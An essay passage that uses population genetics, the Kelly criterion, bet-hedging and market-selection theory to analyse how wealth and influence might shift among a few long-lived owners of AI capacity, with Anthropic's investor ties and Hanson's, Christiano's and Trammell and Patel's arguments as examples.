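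Investment also ties the companies together. Amazon was to own 14.7% of Anthropic and Google 13.7% after the share sale, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Projects Amazon at 14.7%, Google at 13.7%* (2026). The article also quotes Anthropic as saying that Amazon, Google and Microsoft "simultaneously serve as our investors, customers, distribution partners, and competitors". Technopolis News' *Amazon and Google to hold nearly 30% of Anthropic after IPO* (2026) reports that several of Anthropic's suppliers, including Nvidia and Broadcom, agreed to buy $26 billion of its non-voting stock in the same round.

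Some financial ties between competitors matter only if one of them fails. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) describes $34.5 billion of loans for TPUs that Anthropic will lease. Broadcom, which helps to make the chips, has promised to cover much of the lenders' loss if Anthropic stops paying, up to a reported $29 billion. Google, one of Anthropic's main competitors, gives similar support to the rent on five data centres meant for Anthropic, so it would lose money if Anthropic failed.

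In an invented example of cross-holding, two equal firms each own 14 per cent of the other. If one firm's business grows by 10 per cent while the other's stands still, the first firm's wealth rises by 8.6 per cent and the second's by 1.4 per cent. Cross-holding thus reduces the growth gap from 10 percentage points to 7.2, or 72 per cent of its former size. The variance of the firms' shares falls further, to 52 per cent, which is the square of 0.72. Selection and drift both slow, but drift slows more. A real difference in skill therefore counts for slightly more relative to luck, even though the firms' fortunes are less separate.

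Google and Amazon own stakes in Anthropic, but Anthropic owns no comparable share of either company. These stakes carry no ordinary votes, so Anthropic's growth makes Google richer without giving it much say over Anthropic's goals.

### From the index to drift

The effective number of owners looks like the effective population size of the geneticists, and under one condition it can stand in for the number of owners in the drift formulas. Let x be the combined share of all owners who follow some strategy. Call the sum of their squared shares A, and the sum for everyone else B, so that A and B add up to H. The argument used earlier for equal owners then gives

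yearly variance of x = σ²[(1 − x)²A + x²B]

If the strategy's followers are neither larger nor smaller than other owners, A is about xH and B is about (1 − x)H. The variance is then x(1 − x)σ²H, which is the formula for equal owners with the number of owners replaced by 1/H.

The substitution fails, sometimes badly, when owners' strategies are correlated with their size. Suppose that only Google, which owns a quarter of the world's chips, follows a certain strategy. Chance then moves the strategy's share as much as it would among 4.8 equal owners, not the 8 given by the index. If very many small owners held that quarter instead, the figure would be 24, because their chance gains and losses would largely cancel out.

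Even where the condition holds, the index describes the shares at one moment, while effective population size describes how far they drift over time. Converting one to the other requires knowing how volatile the holdings are. Drift depends on N/σ², as shown earlier, so eight effective owners have an effective population size of 800 if their holdings fluctuate by 10 per cent a year, and about 90 if they fluctuate by 30 per cent.

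The shares also change over time, and the most concentrated years add the most drift. If volatility stays the same but there are eight effective owners for nine years and two in the tenth, the decade has as much drift as one with 6.2 owners throughout. That figure is the harmonic mean; the ordinary average is 7.4. Geneticists average the sizes of animal populations in the same way, because a brief bottleneck also increases drift there.

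A closer counterpart in genetics to the inverse of the Herfindahl index is the effective number of alleles, or variants of a gene. Motoo Kimura and James Crow defined it in 1964 as one divided by the sum of the alleles' squared frequencies. It measures a population's current variety, which can be very low in a large population if one variant has just swept through it, and briefly high in a small one.

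### Hanson's argument about cultures

The economist Robin Hanson has a theory that losing variety and weak selection both do damage over time, though he applies it to whole cultures. *Our Big Oops* compares humanity to a driver, who stays on the road as long as steering corrects errors faster than bumps and bends create them. For cultures, the steering is natural selection among ways of life, which requires enough variety and enough selection pressure. The bumps and bends are changes in the environment and within each culture.

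On Hanson's account, selection still kept cultures adaptive three hundred years ago. There were hundreds of thousands of peasant cultures, all reluctant to change and often tested by war, famine and disease. When one changed for the worse, its neighbours soon replaced it. Those cultures have since merged into a few hundred national ones and then, among elites, into more or less a single world culture. Cultures now hardly ever die, the world economy doubles in less than twenty years, and people admire activists who change norms for reasons that have little to do with a culture's survival.

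Hanson limits the claim to norms that nobody can easily change alone. Technology and business methods still improve at record speed, because one firm can try something new and others can copy it. His main example of a norm gone wrong is low fertility. He expects that the world's population and economy will peak and decline, and that groups such as the Amish, whose numbers double every twenty years, could dominate within a few centuries.

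Much of this has too clear a direction to be drift in the geneticists' sense. Birth rates, for example, have fallen in one rich country after another. Some explanations also don't require chance. People who have more money and access to contraception may choose smaller families, and habits that suit individuals can spread even when they harm the group, which would be selection at a lower level. Hanson could answer that a single world culture takes a single random walk, so its parts would all move the same way, but one walk gives very little evidence about whether its steps were random.

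Hanson himself writes that cultures may wander at random, and that they may also slide back predictably towards human nature, for example towards laziness or short-sightedness, once selection stops preventing this. Biologists call the second pattern relaxed selection. The broken vitamin C gene that all humans carry is a likely example. Our ancestors ate plenty of fruit, so selection no longer removed broken copies, and random mutations break a gene far more often than they repair one. The objection therefore shows that "drift" is the wrong word for much of what Hanson describes, but it does not refute the claim that selection among a few cultures that never die is too weak to correct their errors.

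*Trying to understand Hanson's Cultural Drift argument* asks why anyone should mind if the Amish replace a culture that has stopped having children, since selection would then be working as it should. Hanson replied that people value things about their own culture that would disappear with it, just as admirers of Rome had reason to dread its fall. He thereby concedes that the loss is a loss by the standards of the culture that dies. *Considerations on Cultural Drift* accepts most of Hanson's diagnosis but doubts his forecast, particularly the claim that a shrinking population would end innovation, since research institutions and AI could make up for fewer people.

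Hanson's reasoning suggests a danger for a few long-lived owners of AI that the effective number does not measure. The goals of a company or a state can change from within, when a founder retires or a new government takes office. Competition among thousands of firms that can fail would remove many of the changes that hurt growth, but a change for the worse could last a very long time if there were only five owners and none ever failed. Obedient AI might hold an owner to its original aims, or it might obey each new leader as fully as it obeyed the last. Hanson thinks that human-level AI would add to cultural selection only if it were free to develop its own cultures, and AI that does what a few owners want would not have that freedom.

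His point about a single elite culture also applies to the count of labs. All five labs in Epoch's estimates belong to American companies, and their leaders read many of the same things and hire from the same pool of researchers. If all five wanted the same future, there would still be 4.5 effective users of compute, but competition among them could not change which goal prevailed.

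## Long-run growth as fitness and the cost of volatility

Volatility lowers an owner's long-run growth rate as well as adding noise around it. The drift formulas included the noise but held the growth rate fixed. An owner whose holdings swing widely usually ends up with less than a steadier owner with the same average yearly gain. Since fitness here means long-run growth, wider swings lower an owner's fitness.

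### Why compound growth follows the geometric mean

Suppose a gambler repeatedly stakes everything on a fair coin. Heads adds 50 per cent to the gambler's wealth and tails takes away 40 per cent, so the expected gain is 5 per cent a round. But one head and one tail multiply wealth by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9, a loss of 10 per cent over two rounds, or about 5 per cent a round. *The time interpretation of expected utility theory* (2018) uses this gamble to show that expected wealth can grow exponentially while every individual gambler's wealth eventually shrinks.

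After 100 rounds, the average wealth of a large crowd of such gamblers would be 131 times the starting sum, but the typical gambler would have 0.5 per cent of that sum left. Only about one gambler in a hundred throws the 62 heads needed to finish above the average, and those few fortunes are large enough to pull the average up.

The typical result depends on the geometric mean, the nth root of the product of n growth factors. In *Daniel Bernoulli (1738)*, Stearns (2000) traces the idea to the Swiss mathematician and gives a biological example. Two lineages both average 2.5 offspring per generation, but one alternates between 2 and 3 and the other between 1 and 4. After six generations the first has 216 descendants and the second has 64.

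A short derivation gives the cost of the swings. Let R be the growth factor in a round, with average μ and variance σ². Logarithms turn the product of many growth factors into a sum, so growth per round settles in the long run at

G = exp(average of ln R)

Starrfelt and Kokko (2012), in *Bet-hedging*, write R as μ(1 + x), where x is the proportional deviation from the average. For small x, ln(1 + x) is about x − x²/2. The average of x is zero and the average of x² is σ²/μ², which leads to

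G ≈ μ − σ²/(2μ)

When μ is close to 1, compound growth is therefore roughly average growth minus the volatility drag, which is half the variance. For the coin, σ is 0.45, so the drag is about 10 percentage points, which turns an average gain of 5 per cent into a typical loss of 5 per cent.

In the invented case of the five owners, the magnate grew at a steady 10 per cent a year and the company at a steady 9. If the magnate's growth still averaged 10 per cent but had a volatility of 30 per cent, it would compound at only about 5.9 per cent and fall behind the company. A volatility of 15 per cent would cancel the magnate's one-point lead.

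Volatility lowers the long-run growth of owners who put their profits into more data centres, because reinvestment makes their returns multiply over time. A gambler who stakes the same sum in every round adds up gains instead, and *Evaluating gambles using dynamics* (2014) points out that fluctuations then leave long-run growth unchanged.

### The Kelly criterion

Owners can usually choose how much to put at risk. In 1956 John Kelly, a researcher at Bell Labs, proposed staking whatever fraction of wealth makes the average logarithm of wealth grow fastest. Suppose a bet pays b times the stake with probability p and otherwise loses the stake. If the gambler stakes a fraction f, the logarithm of wealth grows on average by p ln(1 + bf) + (1 − p) ln(1 − f) per round. This is largest when

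f = p − (1 − p)/b

With a 60 per cent chance of winning at even odds, the formula gives a stake of 20 per cent of wealth, and wealth then compounds at about 2 per cent a toss. A larger stake raises the average gain but raises the drag faster. Growth stops at a stake of about 39 per cent, and above that wealth shrinks towards zero. Someone who stakes everything gains 20 per cent a toss on average but has only a 0.6 per cent chance of having any money left after ten tosses. For the coin that gains 50 per cent or loses 40, the best stake is a quarter of wealth, and any stake above half makes wealth shrink.

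Overconfidence can eliminate growth under this rule. A gambler who believes the chance of winning is 60 per cent stakes 20 per cent of their wealth, but gets no growth if the true chance is 55 per cent.

Breiman proved in *Optimal Gambling Systems for Favorable Games* (1961) that Kelly's rule eventually beats every essentially different strategy. With probability one, the ratio of the Kelly bettor's fortune to that of a rival using such a strategy grows without limit. The Kelly bettor also needs the least time, on average, to reach a very large target fortune. The proof assumes an endless series of independent bets, known odds and infinitely divisible money.

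The Kelly bettor can take a long time to get ahead. On the 60 per cent coin, someone who stakes twice the Kelly fraction has a 60 per cent chance of leading after the first toss. After ten tosses, the Kelly bettor has a 62 per cent chance of leading, and it takes about 250 tosses for that chance to reach 95 per cent. *On the Extensive Number of Plays to Achieve Superior Performance with the Geometric Mean Strategy* finds that the wait is short when risks are low but can be very long for risky undertakings, and gives business ventures as a typical case.

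The economist Paul Samuelson accepted the mathematics but not the advice. In *The "Fallacy" of Maximizing the Geometric Mean in Long Sequences of Investing or Gambling* (1971), he disputed the belief that the fastest-growing strategy must be nearly the best for any investor with a long horizon. In *Why We Should Not Make Mean Log of Wealth Big* (1979), he granted that the Kelly investor will almost surely beat "me who acts to meet my own tastes for risk", but saw no reason to change those tastes.

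In *A response to Professor Paul A. Samuelson's objections to Kelly capital growth*, Ziemba (2016) concedes most of this and simulates the results of Kelly betting. Each investor started with 1,000 and made 700 bets in a row, with an average profit of 14 per cent of the stake on each bet. In a thousand runs, the median Kelly investor finished with about 17,000, and 166 finished with more than 100,000. But 130 made no profit, and the unluckiest finished with 18. Among investors who staked half as much, the median was about 8,000, and only 46 made no profit. Ziemba recommends smaller stakes to people who want more security.

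Samuelson's objection is about what a person should choose, but he agreed with his opponents about which owners end up large. *Group Selection as Behavioral Adaptation to Systematic Risk* notes that the geometric mean is better justified as a criterion in biology than in investing, because an investor may have any taste for risk. Long-lived owners of AI fall somewhere in between. They choose their own risks, as investors do, but those whose choices slow their long-run growth lose share whether or not they care about losing it.

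Selection can therefore favour some goals over others, to some extent. A magnate who wants to settle as many planets as possible, and values the thousandth as much as the first, would stake nearly everything on any favourable bet, while a foundation that has promised to keep its hospitals open would stake very little. Given enough time, both would fall behind an owner with the same opportunities and a more moderate attitude to risk. Trading in markets complicates this result, because owners then affect the prices that others face.

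Owners may also adjust how much risk they take without selection. In an experiment reported in *Ergodicity-breaking reveals time optimal decision making in humans* (2019), people were more cautious when gains and losses were proportional to their wealth than when they were fixed amounts, and their caution came close to the level that maximises long-run growth.

An owner who wants a large share of total wealth, and not just a large fortune, should sometimes depart from Kelly's rule. *The Growth of Relative Wealth and the Kelly Criterion* (Lo, Orr and Zhang, 2018) models two investors. The first follows a fixed strategy close to Kelly's, and the second tries to maximise its expected share of their combined wealth at a given date. If they start with equal wealth, Kelly's rule is about right for the second investor. If the second investor starts with more than half, it should depart from Kelly's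 rule in the same direction as the first, and if it starts with less than half, in the opposite direction.

Suppose both owners bet on the coin that gains 50 per cent or loses 40, and the rival stakes 20 per cent instead of the Kelly fraction of 25. Lo and colleagues' formula for a single round then gives a best stake of about 23 per cent for an owner with four-fifths of the total, and just under a third for an owner with one-fifth. The large owner has less share left to gain, so it does better to bet more like its rival, so that both gain or lose together. The foundation, with 4 per cent, would have the most reason to bet heavily.

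### Bet-hedging

Desert plants face a version of Kelly's problem. *Internal cues for optimizing reproduction in a varying environment* sets out a model, published by Dan Cohen in 1966, in which each seed of an annual plant either germinates or waits in the soil. A seed that germinates produces Y new seeds in a good year and none in a bad year. A seed that waits survives to the next year with probability V.

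If good years come at random with probability p, long-run growth is fastest when the fraction of seeds that germinate is p − (1 − p)V/(Y − V). This is Kelly's formula with odds of (Y − V)/V. Suppose half of all years are good, Y is 8 and V is 0.8. A plant whose seeds all germinate averages four new seeds for each old one, but its line dies out in the first bad year. A plant that germinates 44 per cent of its seeds averages only 2.2, but its line typically grows by a third each year.

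Biologists call this bet-hedging, which means accepting fewer offspring on average in return for less variation in their number. *Predicting evolutionarily stable strategies from functional responses of Sonoran Desert annuals to precipitation* calls delayed germination the classic example and reports that earlier research had clearly demonstrated it in Sonoran Desert plants.

There are two ways to hedge. Starrfelt and Kokko compare four types of plant in a place where wet and dry years are equally common. One type does best in dry years and another in wet years. A generalist does moderately well in both. It has the lowest average of the four but outgrows both specialists in the long run. The fourth type produces a mixture of wet-year and dry-year seeds, and it outgrows the generalist. Its individual plants are about as vulnerable to the weather as the specialists, but they don't all fail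 in the same year.

In Starrfelt and Kokko's formula, the variance of a strategy's yearly growth is ρσ², where σ² is the variance for one individual and ρ is the correlation between individuals that follow the strategy. The generalist lowers σ², while the mixed type mainly lowers ρ.

The correlation also explains a distinction that John Gillespie drew in the 1970s. When a drought hits every plant of a type, the type's success varies between generations, and the drag is the full σ²/2 however many plants there are. When each plant has its own luck with frost or grazing animals, the variation is within a generation and largely averages out in a big population. Hedging against that variation has almost no benefit, and would be a losing strategy if it reduced the type's average success even slightly.

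In *An Evolutionary Model of Bounded Rationality and Intelligence*, Thomas Brennan and Andrew Lo present a general model of how selection produces attitudes to risk. Individuals inherit a tendency to choose one or the other of two actions, each of which yields an uncertain number of offspring. If each individual's luck is independent, selection favours those who always take the action that yields more offspring on average. If everyone who takes an action shares the same luck, selection can favour individuals who choose at random, as Cohen's seeds do, because some of them always survive. This holds even if no individual can tell whether the risks are shared.

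### Why the number of holders matters

Suppose several owners of equal size follow the same strategy, each with a volatility of 30 per cent a year. If their shocks are independent, the drag on the growth of their combined holdings is about 4.5 percentage points a year divided by the number of owners. With a thousand owners the drag is negligible, with five it is 0.9 points, and with one it is the full 4.5. When there are only a handful of owners and each has its own strategy, every strategy bears the full drag, so a risky strategy that would spread through a large population can lose in a small one.

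Averaging across several owners doesn't last unless they share their wealth. *Cooperation Evolution in Random Multiplicative Environments* (2008) models gamblers who divide their wealth equally with their partners after each round. With the coin that gains 50 per cent or loses 40, a lone gambler typically loses 5 per cent a round, two who share almost break even, three gain 1.6 per cent and five gain 3 per cent, although the bet is the same.

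Five gamblers who never share have the same average gain, but it soon depends on a single lucky member. Most of the average comes from gamblers who throw about 71 per cent heads. By a rough calculation, a group of five can be expected to include one of them for about 17 rounds, and a group of a thousand for about 73. After that the group's combined wealth falls behind the average and eventually shrinks. Permanent owners who share a strategy but keep separate accounts have the same problem. Moths avoid it because each generation starts again with individuals of equal size.

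### How gamblers can stay ahead

A losing strategy can still produce winners for a long time. In 100 rounds with the same coin, a gambler needs at least 56 heads to finish ahead of someone who held cash, and the chance of that is about 14 per cent. If five owners gamble independently, the chance that at least one finishes ahead is about 52 per cent, and with twenty owners it rises to about 95 per cent. If all five bet on the same tosses, the chance is still only 14 per cent.

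After 100 rounds, there is about a 13 per cent chance that at least one of the five has thrown 60 or more heads and multiplied its wealth at least 49-fold. Someone who studied only the richest owner would conclude that bold betting works, although the typical gambler has lost almost everything. The length of the contest matters a great deal, because after 1,000 rounds the chance that any of the five is ahead falls below 0.1 per cent.

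Strategies with rare disasters can look good for even longer. Suppose a careful owner grows 10 per cent a year, while a reckless one grows 12 per cent but has a 2 per cent chance each year of losing nine-tenths of its holdings. In the long run, the reckless owner compounds at about 7 per cent a year. But it has a 36 per cent chance of going fifty years without a disaster, in which case it would hold two and a half times as much as the careful owner. With five independent reckless owners, there is a 90 per cent chance that at least one avoids disaster for fifty years. Stearns notes that in nature, when bad years are very rare, risk-prone strategies could outcompete cautious ones for hundreds or thousands of generations.

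Population size can reverse the result. Weissman, Raynes and Weinreich (2024), in *Beyond the (geometric) mean*, simulated hedgers in populations of different sizes and found that hedging can be harmful in small populations and beneficial in large ones. They found the same reversal with realistic values for a species of poppy and for *Salmonella* bacteria. One likely reason is that a contest in a small population often ends before the bad year comes, so the hedger has given up growth for protection it never used. A contest among five owners that ended early would be biased against hedging in the same way.

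Risk is also more attractive to those who are already failing. Okabe, Yoshimura and Ito (2025), in *Geometric‐Mean Fitness Does Not Correspond to Long‐Term Survival Probability*, simulated populations that all shrank by 5 per cent a generation in the long run but fluctuated by different amounts. Those that fluctuated more were more likely to survive 100 generations, since only a run of luck could save a shrinking population.

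A deadline has a similar effect. Breiman also worked out how to maximise the chance of reaching a target within a fixed number of tosses, which can require much larger bets than Kelly's rule. A gambler who has a quarter of the target and two tosses left on the 60 per cent coin can reach it only by staking everything twice. This works 36 per cent of the time, while betting the Kelly stake can't reach the target at all. If owners believe that growth will soon end and that only the largest will have a say afterwards, those who are behind have a reason to bet everything.

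Risk-takers can also win for reasons unrelated to luck. In *Evolutionary selection pressures give rise to risky preferences in value-based decision-making*, Wu and Pulcu (2026) ran contests among 1,000 strategies for choosing between gambles, and risk-seeking strategies usually won. They argue that these strategies won because they were better at detecting which gamble had the higher average payoff. The result is therefore weak evidence about whether owners who take on more volatility will prosper.

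### Ruin

The half-variance rule works for moderate swings but fails for total loss. If an owner has a 1 per cent chance each year of losing everything, the rule implies that this reduces growth by about 1.5 percentage points a year. But no rate of growth can offset the risk in the long run, because zero multiplied by anything is still zero. The owner has a 61 per cent chance of lasting fifty years and less than a 1 per cent chance of lasting five hundred.

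The same risk does little harm to a strategy with many independent followers. If a thousand owners each accept a 1 per cent yearly chance of ruin in return for 3 extra points of growth, the strategy as a whole gains about 2 points a year for as long as many of them survive. With five followers, the chance that all are ruined is 10 per cent within a century and 78 per cent within three, unless new owners take up the strategy. If one accident could ruin all the followers at once, their number gives no protection. *A Model of the Effect of Uncertainty on the C elegans L2/L2d Decision*, a study of a roundworm's development, concludes that when chance affects a whole population alike, no possible gain justifies a risk of extinction.

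*On Pareto theory of circulation of elites* (2014) suggests that rich families rarely stay on top because they overbet. Anyone who regularly stakes more than the critical fraction of their wealth is almost certain to be ruined eventually, however rich they are, and the article argues that most people do. But its evidence concerns the financial decisions of average individuals, and an owner with an honest and capable AI adviser would have less excuse for the mistake. Such an owner might still overbet on purpose, for the sake of rank or to meet a deadline.

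### Whether a very large owner can diversify

Bernoulli's 1738 paper gives an example in which a richer merchant can better bear the same risk. A merchant in St Petersburg is waiting for a cargo worth 10,000 rubles, and five ships in a hundred are lost on the route. Insurance costs 800 rubles, although the average loss is 500. Using the geometric mean, Bernoulli calculated that the merchant should buy insurance if his other wealth is below about 5,000 rubles and take the risk if it is above. He also advised dividing goods among several ships.

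A large owner of AI capacity can do the same with projects. The five gamblers who share their winnings could be five divisions of one company that moves money between them after every round. The company would typically grow by 3 per cent a round, while five separate owners with one project each would typically shrink by 5 per cent. Diversification can therefore make a large owner grow faster than small ones even when its ideas are no better.

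Small owners can close much of this gap if they can buy shares in one another's projects. Companies can do this more easily than states, because states do not sell shares in their armies.

Diversification reduces only the risks that projects don't share. By the earlier formula for correlated shocks, splitting capital equally among five projects, each with a volatility of 30 per cent and a correlation of one half with the others, reduces the drag from 4.5 percentage points a year to 2.7, and adding more projects can't bring it below 2.25. Data centres in different countries may have separate floods and power cuts, but they often depend on the same chip factories and the same demand for AI.

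Some risks, such as a bad decision by the leader or a court-ordered breakup, affect the owner as a whole, so buying more data centres does not spread them. Obedient AI could make these risks worse. If all of an owner's systems carry out the same plan, a mistake in the plan affects every project at once, much as a drought kills every wet-year plant. The owner could hedge, as plants that produce mixed seeds do, by running different plans in different divisions. It would have to accept that, in most years, some divisions were following a plan it believed to be second best.

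## What competition among capital owners favours and how long it takes

Owners of capital mostly trade with one another, so each owner's purchases change the prices the others face. The success of a strategy therefore depends partly on who else is in the market, unlike a bet on a coin at fixed odds. Economists have argued about selection under these conditions since the early 1950s, when Armen Alchian and Milton Friedman used it to defend the standard assumption that firms maximise profit.

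Critics of the assumption that firms maximise profit said that managers lack the information to do so. Friedman replied in 1953 that firms that happen to act like profit maximisers prosper and expand while others lose resources, so economists can treat the survivors as if they had maximised profit. Alchian had made a weaker claim in 1950. Blume and Easley (2007) point out in *Market Competition and Selection* that he thought only that markets reward firms for beating their actual rivals. In a race, he wrote, "the award goes to the relatively fastest, even if all the competitors loaf".

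When profits are uncertain, firms that maximise profit may not survive. In a 1999 model by Dutta and Radner, a firm that maximises the expected value of its dividends pays out everything above a fixed reserve, because its shareholders would rather have the cash. A long enough run of losses exhausts any fixed reserve, so such a firm is almost certain to fail eventually. Firms that pay out less have some chance of lasting for ever. In the invented case of the five owners, this would favour the magnate, who pays no dividends, over the listed company.

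### Patience and accurate beliefs

Applied to investors, the same idea is that people who forecast badly lose their money to people who forecast well. This is called the market selection hypothesis. Sandroni in 2000, and Blume and Easley more generally in 2006, proved it under certain conditions. The most important is that markets are complete, meaning that for every possible future event, traders can buy a contract that pays out if it happens.

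Blume and Easley (2008), in *Market Selection and Asset Pricing*, explain the mechanism with a model, illustrated here with invented numbers. A coin lands heads 60 per cent of the time. One trader knows this, while another believes the coin is fair. Both have logarithmic utility, so they follow Kelly's rule and divide their bets between heads and tails in proportion to the probabilities they believe in. Each toss that lands heads multiplies the informed trader's wealth relative to the other's by 60/50, or 1.2, and each that lands tails multiplies it by 40/50, or 0.8. In the long run, the informed trader's relative wealth grows by about 2 per cent a toss.

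Traders can also differ in patience. Economists measure patience by a discount factor, β, which is the value someone places on consumption next year relative to consumption now. In this model a trader with a β of 0.95 spends 5 per cent of its wealth each year and invests the rest. Blume and Easley combine patience and accuracy in a single number:

survival index = ln β − Σ p ln(p/q)

Here p is the true probability of an outcome, q is the probability the trader assigns to it, and the sum runs over all outcomes. The sum is zero for a trader with correct beliefs and grows as the beliefs get worse. If a trader's index is below the highest in the market, that trader's share of consumption tends to zero over time.

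Patience can therefore make up for mistakes. If the informed trader has a β of 0.95 and the misinformed one a β of 0.98, with one toss a year, their indexes are −0.051 and −0.040. The misinformed trader gains about 1.1 percentage points a year on the informed one and eventually owns nearly everything. Market prices then reflect the mistaken belief that the coin is fair.

If two traders have exactly the same index, neither wins, and the ratio of their wealth wanders at random. Blume and Easley show that in the logarithmic model with equal patience, each trader will repeatedly, without end, hold nearly all the wealth and then almost none. AI owners with equally good strategies could likewise change places without any being eliminated.

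Attitudes to risk don't appear in the index, though they matter when saving is fixed, because investors who follow the Kelly criterion then do best. In these models traders also choose how much to save, and if the economy's total size is bounded, only patience and accuracy matter for survival.

In an economy that grows without limit, the shape of a trader's preferences matters again. For the usual family of utility functions, Blume and Easley's result amounts to subtracting γn from the index, where n is the economy's growth rate and γ, the coefficient of relative risk aversion, measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as someone gets richer. This effect works mostly through saving rather than risk, because a person with a high γ who expects to be much richer later has less reason to save now. Muraviev (2011), in *Market selection with learning and catching up with the Joneses*,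 likewise finds that the less risk-averse investor survives in a growing economy.

This term could become very important if AI makes the economy grow quickly. Suppose two owners are equally patient and equally well informed, but one has a γ of 1 and the other a γ of 2. Once the owner with the lower γ dominates, the other's consumption grows only half as fast as the economy. The gap between these growth rates is 1.5 percentage points a year if the economy grows by 3 per cent, and 25 points if it grows by 50 per cent. Rapid growth would therefore favour goals that are hard to satisfy. A magnate who wants to own as many planets as possible has more reason to keep saving than a government that mainly wants decent pensions for its citizens.

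### When nobody can bet against the optimist

Complete markets let better-informed traders profit from other people's mistakes. When markets are incomplete, an overconfident trader can end up richer than a well-informed one. In an example by Blume and Easley, two traders can save only by buying a single asset. One knows that it will double their money each period, and the other wrongly believes that it will triple it. The optimist saves more because saving looks more rewarding. The two start with equal wealth, but after ten periods the well-informed trader has less than 2 per cent of their combined total. A contract that paid out only if the asset doubled in value would let the informed trader bet against the optimist, but the example's market doesn't offer one.

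Blume and Easley admit that the example is contrived, and Sandroni found that traders with logarithmic utility and correct beliefs have an advantage even in incomplete markets. But the market for AI capacity is far from complete. If a government or a private company overestimates what its data centres will earn, its rivals have few ways to bet against it, and it builds more data centres than they do. Selection may favour this optimism as long as it leads to more investment and not to bankruptcy.

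Another defence of overconfident traders depends on there being many of them. In 1991, De Long, Shleifer, Summers and Waldmann argued that most such traders would fall behind, but that a lucky few would grow rich fast enough to raise the group's total share of wealth. Blume and Easley reply that this requires an infinite supply of traders. In their model, any finite group eventually loses its share because its members' exceptional luck runs out. This defence is even weaker for a handful of owners than for a stock market.

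### Influence without wealth

Friedman also assumed that traders who lose their money lose their influence on prices. *The Price Impact and Survival of Irrational Traders* (Kogan, Ross and colleagues, 2003) challenged this with a model in which such traders' influence can persist even when they do not survive. Someone convinced that a crash is coming might own very little and still buy enough insurance against one to affect its price.

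In *Market Selection* (Kogan, Ross and colleagues, 2009), the same economists worked out when this effect disappears. If relative risk aversion stays below some ceiling, or the economy's size is bounded, traders with worse forecasts eventually lose both their wealth and their influence on prices. If risk aversion can rise without limit, they may keep both, or only their influence. Influence on prices depends on how much a trader's share of consumption fluctuates, and a very small share can still fluctuate a great deal in proportion to its size.

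Investors can also lose influence over prices faster than they lose wealth. Easley and Yang, in *Loss Aversion, Survival and Asset Prices*, studied investors who mind losses more than they enjoy gains. These investors stop buying shares long before they run out of money, so the other investors set share prices. Similarly, an owner that held much of the world's AI capacity but never bid for land or chips would have little effect on their prices.

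### How long selection takes

The theorems describe what happens given unlimited time. Yan (2008), in *Natural Selection in Financial Markets*, used a model with realistic numbers to estimate how long selection takes. Some investors in the model know the economy's average growth rate and others have it wrong. If they are otherwise identical, those who have it wrong cannot survive in the long run, but Yan's calibrations show that selection is "excessively slow". Even a slight difference in preferences can let an investor with badly mistaken beliefs dominate the market.

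A rough calculation shows why selection can be so slow. Suppose two Kelly investors divide their wealth between cash and shares with a volatility of 20 per cent a year, and one of them overestimates the average return on shares by 2 percentage points. That investor puts an extra half of its wealth into shares. This large mistake reduces its growth by only about half a percentage point a year, so its wealth relative to the other investor's typically takes about 140 years to halve.

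Easley and Yang found similar delays. In their calibrated economies, loss-averse investors still had, on average, more than half their initial share of wealth after 100 years. A 2 per cent difference in patience was enough to reverse the outcome. Dumas, Kurshev and Uppal (2005), in *What Can Rational Investors Do About Excessive Volatility and Sentiment Fluctuations?*, concluded that rational investors can do little to eliminate excessive volatility "except in the very long run".

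Luck adds to the delay. Blume and Easley write the contest between two traders as a steady trend plus random noise that averages to zero, and the same approach gives a simple measure of how long two owners of AI would have to compete before strategy outweighs luck. Suppose the owners start with equal holdings, each has a yearly volatility of σ, and their yearly returns have a correlation of ρ. The difference between their growth rates in a given year has an average of g, the growth gap, and a variance of

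σ² + σ² − 2ρσ² = 2σ²(1 − ρ)

After T years, the faster owner's expected lead, measured in logarithms, is gT. If luck in one year is independent of luck in the next, the standard deviation of the lead is the square root of 2σ²(1 − ρ)T. Setting the two equal gives

T = 2σ²(1 − ρ)/g²

At that point the faster owner has an 84 per cent chance of being ahead. Raising the chance to 95 per cent takes about 2.7 times as long. The following table gives T for a volatility of 20 per cent.

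| Growth gap (points a year) | Correlation 0 | Correlation 0.5 | Correlation 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3,200 years | 1,600 years | 320 years |
| 1 | 800 years | 400 years | 80 years |
| 5 | 32 years | 16 years | 3 years |
| 15 | 4 years | 2 years | 4 months |

The time T is inversely proportional to the square of the gap, so if the gap is five times as large, T is one twenty-fifth as long. Correlation between the owners' shocks also shortens T, because shared shocks leave their relative positions unchanged.

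A gap of one percentage point is a large advantage by ordinary standards, but 400 years is longer than nearly all companies and most states have lasted. Selection that slow would have little effect on the shares of a few owners before something else changed them.

### When machines do the work

AI could speed up selection and also make an owner's advantage last longer. The AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano has described a deliberately naive model of wealth accumulation, in which whoever controls the world's resources this year also controls what they produce, and so controls next year's resources. In his model, owners who care mostly about the distant future invest nearly everything, while others spend now. The patient owners' share grows until they control almost everything. Shares then stay roughly constant until some of these owners become less patient.

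Christiano points out that nobody in the real world invests on anything like that scale. He attributes this mainly to the fact that people are the most important resource, and no investor can control what the next generation will want or do. Whoever builds machines, by contrast, can own and control them. If machine intelligence made human labour economically unimportant, the naive model might become fairly accurate. Christiano calls this plausible but far from certain. Intent alignment would meet one of the model's requirements, because an owner's machines would keep serving the owner's goals.

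In December 2025, the economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel made a related argument that attracted much more attention. *Capital in the 22nd Century* argues that after full automation, and without strong redistribution, nearly everything will eventually belong to those who were wealthiest at the start, or their heirs, and specifically to those among them who save most and invest for long-run growth.

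Trammell and Patel start from economist Thomas Piketty's 2013 claim that inequality tends to grow because the rich save more and earn higher returns. They think he was wrong about the past. Extra hammers are of little use without extra workers, so as the rich accumulated capital, its returns fell and wages rose. They compare this to a few people who own all the oases in a desert. If every owner digs new wells, water becomes so cheap that the owners' combined income falls.

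Whether accumulation corrects itself in this way depends on the elasticity of substitution, ε, which measures how easily capital can replace labour. In the standard model with a constant ε,

capital income / labour income is proportional to (K/L)^(1 − 1/ε)

where K is the amount of capital and L the amount of labour. Suppose capital now receives a third of all income and its amount doubles. If ε is 0.5, capital's share falls to 20 per cent. If ε is 2, it rises to 41 per cent. Economists call capital and labour gross substitutes when ε is above 1, and this is the condition that Trammell and Patel's argument requires. They cite a review of 2,419 estimates, which found strong evidence that capital does not substitute so easily for labour in the United States. They expect this to change once robots and computers can do every job, because another robot would then remain useful however many there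 already were.

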